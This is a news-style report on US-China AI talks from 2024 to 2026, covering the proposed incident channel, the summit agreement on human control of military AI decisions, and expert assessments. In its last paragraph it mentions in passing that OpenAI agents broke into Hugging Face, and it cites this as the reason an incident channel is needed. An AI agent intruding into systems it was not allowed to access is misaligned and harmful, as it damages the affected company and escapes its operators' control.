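The United States and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the change of US administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the fact that the diplomats and White House staff who ran them had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, though at first only China announced it as a formal result.

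After the next U.S.-China summit, in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for serious AI incidents. The two sides were to meet again for the dialogue by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would have been a real step towards a shared standard.

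The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting mention no shared test, inspection or threshold for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI. The most specific result concerned the military. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or what counts as a major decision.

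Trump went further the next day and said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him but does not report what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. At the summit in Shenzhen, he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

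Some experts think modest results are the right aim. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends an exchange of technical practices with no negotiated commitments, leaving out export controls and access to American models. Leaving these out should make the talks easier to sustain, but it also removes most of what Washington could offer in return for testing. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, is more pessimistic in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations currently allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

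The incident channel is the most practical part of the dialogue. The need for it is already clear, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could as easily have broken into a Chinese company. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. US federal law does not require such reports. California's law sends them to state officials, so the federal government might have to learn of an incident from those officials or the news before it could notify China.
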